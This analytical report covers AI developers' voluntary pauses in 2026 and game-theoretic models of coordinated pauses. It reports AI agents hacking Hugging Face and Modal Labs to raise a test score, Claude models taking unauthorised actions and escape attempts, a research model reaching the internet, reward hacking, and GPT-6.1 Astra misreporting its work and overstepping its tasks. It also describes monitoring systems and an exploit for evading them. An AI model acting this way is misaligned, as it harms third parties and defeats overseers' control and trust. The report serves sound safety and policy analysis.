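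Kaplan answered that Pachocki's article was a valuable contribution and that he was eager to work on shared measures, but he listed three drawbacks that a complete system would have to deal with. Faisal's summary, that a limit based on pretraining loss would not work, is stronger than Kaplan's own wording. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details.

Kaplan's first objection is that the score leaves out reinforcement learning, and he used OpenAI's models to show it. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

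He also thinks that a company could easily worsen its loss by changing how it trains, without weakening the model. His last and most serious objection is that a limit could make models more dangerous. Companies unable to improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

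Most of Kaplan's case does not depend on trusting him, although Anthropic is a competitor and the measures it prefers might suit its own models. Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning improves a model without changing its perplexity, and Ivanov's independent estimate supports the same conclusion. The claim that reinforcement learning is the riskier stage depends more on Anthropic's internal evidence.

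Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would close the biggest gap in Pachocki's proposal, which allows for "other measurements". They would also bring back some of the problems that perplexity avoids. Developers would again have to choose tests and keep them secret, and models might recognise a test or deliberately do badly on it.

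## Pauses that AI developers have made on their own

AI developers stopped work several times in 2026, with no shared threshold for when to do so. In each case below, the company decided for itself when to stop, how much work to stop and when to resume. This section excludes the weeks that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 spent offline under export controls, because the government forced that pause.

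| When (2026) | What the developer stopped | Trigger | Length, and what ended it | Did a rival stop too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: public release of Claude Mythos Preview | The model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws | No fixed length; later models came in safeguarded and restricted versions | None known |
| April | Anthropic: changes to its training environments | Faulty environments that rewarded cheating | About a month; repairs and a new review process | None known |
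| July and August | OpenAI: some internal use, and training of models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for the training; stronger isolation and monitoring | Anthropic, separately and in part |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run, and parts of Astra's development and release | The attack, and signs that Astra had critical hacking ability | Run restarted on 28 August; Astra came out in September | Anthropic, separately and in part |
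| August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests, its own briefly, and some training environments | Unauthorised actions by Claude models during tests | Several weeks for the training; most of it had resumed by 31 August | OpenAI, separately |
| By mid-September | Meta: release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | None known |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days; repairs and a ban on internet access | None known |
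| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | OpenAI dropped the model and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | None known |

### The model that Anthropic kept from the public

Axios reported that on 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Withholding a model is a good response to that kind of danger because it keeps it away from the people most likely to misuse it.

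The restriction has become a permanent division between products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes Fable 5 as a model for ordinary customers, with safeguards, and Mythos 5 as a model for selected partners, without hacking safeguards.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, doubted Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. She pointed out that the company gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no rate of false positives. In remarks reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she argued that withholding the model suited the company's image while preventing experts from checking its claims. This is a problem because a developer that withholds a model also controls most of the evidence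 for withholding it. A company can remedy this by giving outside testers access without releasing the model to everyone.

### What OpenAI stopped after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Its agents had also hacked into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided for each job whether it could resume.

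OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it ran smaller experiments to see how its models behaved.

A second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said the company had informed the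 administration voluntarily.

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's pause was a response to the attack and how much to Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused training for two weeks after the attack to make its systems more secure. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". If the attack was the main reason, OpenAI acted after harm had been done, but if Astra was, a capability threshold worked roughly as intended, before that model had hurt anyone.

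OpenAI used the pause to separate risky work from the internet and from its other systems. It also extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. This extra computing is still needed after the pause, and a competitor can avoid it by skipping the monitoring.

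The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later OpenAI announced that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July attack, with fake targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never attacked them.

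These are large improvements, but the company that reported them wanted to release the model. The second result, like any perfect score, may also mean that the model recognised the bait as a test.

### Anthropic's pauses, which became public later

On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

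Anthropic was also stopping work. It disclosed in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which a model earns rewards) for several weeks. That last pause is technically consistent with the 14 August statement, since a company can suspend some environments while it continues training the same model in others. But anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would probably have thought that only one had stopped anything.

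Anthropic paused testing after incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during hacking tests. It had been relying mainly on the test environment being set up correctly. Before restarting its own tests, it added a classifier that detects escape attempts, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It resumed outside tests under new rules that require partners to check that the environment is sealed, tell the model exactly what it may do and monitor it as it works.

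Training restarted in stages. By 31 August most reinforcement learning was running again, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for a better classifier. A staged restart is sensible because each piece of work resumes when someone has dealt with its risk, but it is harder for outsiders to follow than a single restart date.

Anthropic disclosed two earlier cases in the same post. In February, it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers wanted. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were building them faster than its review system could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults and reinstated them only after repairing them.

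That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Together these measures seem to have diverted substantial effort from new products. But Anthropic gave this account of the April freeze at least four months after it began. Other developers cannot match a pause they do not know about, and the public cannot credit a company for it or check how long it lasted.

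### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Insider counted this as the company's second pause in three months and noted that it came amid growing reports of agents acting outside their instructions, including on US government websites.

This pause was broader than the one in July. It covered training and testing, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, and OpenAI also had to restart internal use of its frontier models when the pause ended. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India gave 20 September. The later date fits much better with OpenAI's statement that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

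Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and its means of shutting agents down, and barred internet access during frontier training.

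According to The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. This is a modest standard, because agents might still have a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. Meeting it is still a defensible reason to restart, provided the monitors work.

In their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. OpenAI therefore judged for itself whether it had grounds to end the September pause, and the unverified repairs were among the most important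 of those grounds.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Under a shared pause, that delay would have been a serious breach, because other developers would have stayed paused for twice the length of the original pause after OpenAI had resumed training.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the tests behind the decision found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) also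 reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

OpenAI gave up a model launch planned for October after its own staff found a particular fault in safety testing. This is the clearest example in 2026 of a safety test stopping a release. Musk hopes that testing by competitors will have the same result.

The result also shows that a developer cannot assume its next model will be as safe as its last. In early September, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model so far and singled out how well it stayed within the limits of its tasks, but GPT-6.1 then fell short in that area.

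Dropping the model probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company with a single product. GPT-6 Astra had come out that month, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that the company had added two more GPT-6 models the week before and promised others soon. OpenAI also did not cancel the whole GPT-6.1 generation, since its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new everyday model with GPT-6.1 Sol, which customers could already use.

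OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving its predecessor. The launch came a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model with a "High" risk rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. The 50-day delay gave the company time to work on a safer product, but customers still ended the year with a more capable model than the one they had in September. The best way to tell whether the delay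 worked would be to compare GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the tests GPT-6.1 failed.

Meta also held back a release. In mid-September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited the company's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns and had implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. His example supports the idea that a company can act alone when it is worried about its own model, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a developer is less worried than it should be.

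### Whether a competitor's warning has stopped anything

No developer is known to have paused because a competitor tested its model and warned of a problem. Most of the pauses above followed the company's own tests or an incident involving its own models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, contributed to one pause when it reported on 4 August what Mythos 5 had done during the institute's tests.

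OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July was the nearest thing to a warning from a competitor. Anthropic writes that the disclosure prompted it to investigate its own tests. That investigation uncovered the three incidents it reported on 30 July and then led to its pauses. But OpenAI was describing its own agents and had not examined Claude. Anthropic could learn from an honest public account, without early access or a test harness. The episode is therefore better evidence for Musk's idea of regular calls about safety than for his idea of labs testing each other's models.

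There is too little evidence to conclude that competitors' warnings do not work. The only published exchange of tests, in 2025, covered models that were already on sale, so there was no release to delay.

None of these pauses became a coordinated one. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in August, but each did so for its own reasons and restarted on its own schedule. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of pacing: a company's own decisions to put safety before speed, and a field-wide process that requires coordination between government and industry. It says that its actions in 2026 were of the first kind, and that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to do the second.

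### What the companies had promised in writing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company thinks more capable models need. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported the change that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

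The company's reason was that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company achieves little if another soon releases an equally dangerous model. But the resulting promise applies mainly when pausing would do the company little harm. When several companies are close together, as they were throughout 2026, none has a significant lead and the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

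Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the old promise. The roadmap sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and Anthropic hopes it will help departments work together on them. Such goals can push a company to prepare earlier, but missing one does not automatically trigger a pause. Much therefore depends on the risk reports, and METR found in May that part of one did not adequately support its conclusion.

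Anthropic stopped more work in the months after it weakened its promise to pause than it is known to have stopped before. A company can evidently pause without a written commitment, but outsiders then have no agreed standard for judging whether it should have paused when it did not.

According to Fortune, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development of any model at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI paused only part of the work. Some training and testing continued where it met the stricter security rules, and the largest run restarted before OpenAI had publicly confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. OpenAI can reply that the promise was meant to give it time to develop safeguards and that it used the time for that, but its actions fit that purpose more clearly than they fit the promise's wording.

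The April 2025 version of the framework also has an exception under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The exception also gives the least careful developer some influence over other developers' standards.

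The promise may soon change again. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, to cover training as well as release. The new version could well be stricter, but the company is revising its rule for the Critical level within weeks of first having to apply it, and it can do so without anyone else's agreement.

TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* objected in September that no company supporting Amodei's call for restraint had named a model it would delay or said how long a delay should be. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks after Amodei's essay, and Amodei later promised to delay Anthropic's next large training run by at least six weeks. These steps partly address the objection, but no company has said in advance how bad a result would have to be to prompt a delay, or how long that delay would last.

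Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a good sign and thought a fixed delay was the wrong thing to ask for. In her view, pacing means developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they must. That is a better aim than an arbitrary number of weeks, but outsiders would find it difficult to check, since the developer decides how much time is enough.

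Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a real effort, and that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. He expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify a model's alignment internally.

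## When rivals have reason to keep their word

The developers that paused voluntarily in 2026 each decided alone when to stop and when to restart. A coordinated pause is harder because each developer has to keep holding back without being sure that its competitors are doing the same. Axios called the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theory can show what would make a promise to pause worth keeping, though it cannot predict what OpenAI or xAI will do.

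### Two developers and one choice

Suppose two developers each have a new model that worries their testers. Each developer can release its model or hold it back. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the developer.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 for A, 3 for B | 0 for A, 5 for B |
| A releases | 5 for A, 0 for B | 1 for A, 1 for B |

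If B holds back, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and B can reason the same way. So both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Promising beforehand to hold back changes nothing unless breaking the promise brings some penalty.

### How retaliation can hold a pause together

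Developers build new models every few months, so they face this choice repeatedly, and each can punish the other later for cheating now. Suppose both follow what game theorists call a grim trigger, in which each holds back for as long as the other does and releases in every round after the first breach.

The result depends on how much a developer cares about the future. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

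A developer that keeps its word gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping one's word is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is how far the cheater's payoff falls when the punishment starts.

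Permanent retaliation also hurts the company that carries it out, which gets 1 in each round instead of 3. A shorter punishment works nearly as well. If both companies release for three rounds after a breach and then hold back again, the required weight is about 0.54. With two rounds, it is about 0.62. Shorter punishments also do less damage when a company retaliates by mistake, for instance after mistaking ordinary computing work for a secret training run.

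These figures assume that the other developer notices a breach within one round. If cheating goes unnoticed for three rounds, the cheating developer receives 5 three times before its payoff drops. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ³) + δ³, which simplifies to δ³ ≥ 0.5, so the weight δ must be at least about 0.79.

| Rounds of cheating before retaliation | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|
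| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

An ordinary company could meet even the last of these. If a round lasts a month and a company discounts future profits by 1% a month, it gives the next round's profits a weight of 0.99, and cheating would be profitable only if it stayed hidden for more than five and a half years. By that measure, OpenAI's 22-day delay in disclosing that it had restarted training in October would hardly matter. The argument is weak because it assumes that there will always be another round.

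### A lead that ends the game

Retaliation deters cheating only if the cheat still has something to lose. Suppose releasing alone gives it a lead so large that no competitor can catch up. It then gets 5 in every round whatever the others do, which beats 3 per round at any value of δ.

Cheating might give a company only a chance of such a lead. If that chance is *w*, and the usual retaliation follows when the attempt fails, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − *w*). This is 0.67 for a one-in-four chance and 1 for an even chance. No company that discounts the future at all can reach a weight of 1.

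Secrecy makes this worse. Suppose each month of hidden work brings a 10% chance of a decisive lead. If competitors take seven months to notice, the chance of gaining that lead before they do is 52%, and a company gains by cheating even if it cares about the future almost as much as the present. Quick detection therefore matters mostly because any hidden month could decide the race, and much less because companies are impatient.

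How likely such a lead is depends on how AI develops. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that the race may have no end point, in which case companies would keep competing to stay ahead. But they add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once, which weakens the reasons to cooperate. Such rapid progress could most obviously come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.

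*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the pessimistic case furthest. It models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would ruin everyone. Verification slows the race during development but adds instability in the final stage, when one side might break out. Even a player that fully counts its own losses from a catastrophe deploys too early, because the total loss to both players is twice what each one counts. These conclusions follow from the near winner-takes-all assumption, so they fit the end of a race better than the market of 2026, in which several companies were selling similar products.

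### When each would pause if the other did

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a developer does best by releasing alone. A developer that fears its own technology may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose the risk of a shared disaster reduces the payoff from releasing alone from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. The developer now prefers to hold back if it expects its competitor to hold back, because 3 is better than 2. It still prefers to release if it expects its competitor to release, because 1 is better than 0.

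This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It is stable for both developers to hold back or for both to race, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. If *p* is the chance that the competitor holds back, the expected payoff is 3*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for releasing, so holding back is better when *p* is above 0.5. If the payoff for holding back alone were −2 instead of 0, the developer would need to be more than 75% confident that the competitor would hold back.

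In an assurance game, good information about what competitors are doing can be enough to sustain a pause, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma labs must face a threat if they break it.

Some executives have described their own position as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Such statements are easy to make while the condition remains unmet, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do.

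In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all labs to pause training for six months and gathered tens of thousands of signatures. No lab paused, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that none could be confident the others would follow. Companies would have behaved this way in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, so the failed appeal does not show which one the labs face.

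OpenAI stopped training for 11 days in September 2026 without any promise from its competitors. This suggests that pausing alone for a short time harms a lab much less than the worst payoff in the table implies, but it is weak evidence about a six-month pause.

A third possibility is that the companies would rather race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players each get 2 per round and two safe players each get 1, but unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. Racing is therefore better for both until the risk passes about 13%. Companies that think the danger is smaller than that have no shared interest in a pause, and verification would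 not create one. The experiment's main finding, that falling behind drives players to unsafe choices, also suggests that the developers in second or third place will be the hardest to keep in an agreement.

### How much danger it takes to make companies slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) worked out when two companies that care only about profit would race and when they would slow down. Each company can develop its technology at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below that maximum. Whenever the leading company's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

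Three numbers determine the result. The first, α, is how fast a company's own progress raises its profits. The second, β, is how fast its competitor's progress lowers them. The third, *g*, is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum development speed. Fudenberg and Koh then compare the effective rate of disaster, a single figure that summarises the danger of racing, with two cutoffs:

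- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and restraint are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable and a permanent race is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, both companies would be better off if they slowed down together, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. The range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it grows when a competitor's progress hurts more. A coordinated pause is most useful in this range, because it would collapse if there were less danger, and the companies would already have reason to restrain themselves if there were more danger.

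Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs and makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies that keep pace with safety then give up less growth. But a leading company will wait for safety knowledge to catch up only if the gap is fairly small. When the gap is large, waiting means giving up so much that the leader prefers to race and accept the risk. This is a reason to agree on a pause early.

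Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if companies can develop models in secret for a fixed period before deploying them. In the middle range, companies then hold back only if the period is short enough, because otherwise one could build a lasting lead before its competitor responded. They suggest that embedded evaluators who report on unreleased models could shorten this period. They assume that both companies know how dangerous the technology is. Real companies disagree about that, and one that sees little danger will behave as though it were in the first range.

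### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five things that encourage companies to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to a number in the examples above:

- confidence that others will cooperate, which is *p*;
- a larger gain from cooperating together, which is the 3;
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone, which is the 0;
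- a smaller reward for cheating, which is the 5;
- a greater shared cost when everyone races, which would lower the 1.

Cross-lab testing could help or harm several of these conditions at once. Honest reports would build confidence between companies, but one exaggerated warning could destroy it. The commercial advantage of early access may also increase the reward for cheating.

When one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and distrust tends to spread the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, so that one misunderstanding does not lead to endless retaliation. They also warn that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. A promise to have "adequate safeguards", for example, is harder to enforce than a promise of "no training runs above this size".

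Close competition makes cooperation harder because a small amount of cheating can change who is ahead. In 2018, OpenAI offered a remedy by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The promise depends on OpenAI's judgement of which projects are safety-conscious, and when several companies are close together, it may be hard to decide which one to help.

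Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies do not abandon safety to be first. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, legal liability and customers make it expensive for companies to sell unsafe products. These pressures from outside the industry reduce the reward for cheating, which a private promise cannot do by itself.

### When knowing a competitor's strength adds to the danger

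So far, more information has always helped, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) concluded nearly the opposite in *Racing to the Precipice*. Cross-lab testing would produce the kind of information they worried about.

In their model, several teams race once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, which here is 20%.

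How much teams mind losing, called enmity, also varies between model runs. An enmity of 0 means a team does not care who wins, while 1 means it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues used their model to derive formulas for the chance of disaster in three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows the capability of all teams.

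| Situation | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams don't know where they stand. They have less reason to gamble than a team that knows a competitor is close behind, which cuts safety to stay ahead. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Private information is safer than full information in every row except the last, where teams are less hostile and skill matters little.

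Musk's plan would move developers towards the right-hand column. A company that tested a competitor's model two weeks before release would learn how far ahead or behind it was, and might rush out its own model in response.

This drawback is real but probably modest. Developers can already test each other's released models, so with early access they mostly learn the same thing a little sooner. The theoretical model also leaves out why information is useful in a pause. Its teams choose only once, so none of them can discover a breach and respond to it. In a repeated game, knowing whether a competitor has kept its word allows cooperation to last.

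The two results can both be right, because one concerns knowing how strong a competitor is and the other concerns knowing whether it has cheated. A scheme could try to share only the second kind of information, for example by having a neutral tester announce whether a model passed a safety test without publishing its general abilities. The separation would be imperfect, since a test of whether a model can hack into a bank also shows how capable it is. Shared limits on perplexity would have the same drawback, because each company would have to report how advanced its models are.

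Information about whether a rival has stopped can also discourage stopping. In the July model by Fudenberg and Koh, companies that stop cannot restart, and each learns of the other's decision after a delay. If news travels very slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. When news travels faster, each company loses less by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped first. When trust is moderate, somewhat better monitoring can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, and only much better monitoring makes it possible again. Stopping on an agreed date, with checks on the same day, would reduce the temptation to wait for the other to stop first.

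### Checking that a competitor has stopped

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that, with such checks in place, it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and it wanted a rule for what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

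This is the position of a company in an assurance game. It is an expectation rather than a promise, and it depends on a verification system that nobody has built. Under its own terms, Anthropic could decline to pause if one developer near the frontier had not joined or if it found the checks unconvincing. Four months earlier, it had dropped its commitment to pause alone.

Pauses in training or internal use are harder to verify than pauses in sales. Anyone can see whether a company has withdrawn a product from sale, but training happens inside data centres, and internal use can look like any other computing work.

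| Evidence | What it could show | What it would miss | State of readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public observation | Whether customers can use a model | Training and internal use | Ready |
| Computing records | Chips running with no declared purpose | Undeclared computers, and training disguised as other work | No shared system among competitors |
| Inspectors | Dates of training runs, internal use, future plans | Other sites, and anything the company hides | Partly ready at Anthropic, more limited at OpenAI |
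| Whistleblowers | Deliberate deception and spoken orders | Projects known to very few people | Available, but unpredictable |
| Reported metrics | Whether new models are more capable | Models the company does not report | Partly ready, with scores that mostly cannot be compared |

Computing records are the most promising way to check a training pause, because large runs need many chips. A developer could declare how many chips it has and how it used their running time. For example, 100,000 chips running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If the developer can attribute only 60 million of those to customer services and approved safety work, inspectors would ask about the other 12 million.

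A 5% error in such records could still hide 3.6 million chip-hours in this example, enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole month. The developer might also rent computers elsewhere under another name. Even when the total is right, the purpose of the work may be unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at tasks, and much of that computing resembles the work of answering customers.

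Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that the chips and electricity they use have many other purposes. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as proof that countries can build verification for complex technology. But it adds that such systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and that there will not be that much time for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

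Inspectors could settle many questions that records leave open. The METR staff at Anthropic already see much of what the company's own risk teams see, and they could probably confirm when a large run stopped and restarted. But they cannot inspect a data centre they have never heard of, and competitors would need comparable inspectors at every company before relying on any of them. If inspectors had to wait weeks for approval to publish, a company that cheated would gain part of the head start that inspection is supposed to prevent.

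Whistleblowers can reveal what a company keeps out of its records. A large training run needs engineers, and any of them might object to a secret one. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whatever the reason, shows why an employee might hesitate to speak up. Automation may also leave fewer potential witnesses. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and a company whose AI agents do most of the work can let fewer people know about a project.

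Reported metrics are the easiest to start with but also the easiest to cheat on, because a company can leave out its best model or worsen a score on purpose. If inspectors chose which models to measure, companies could no longer leave out their best one, but they could still worsen its score.

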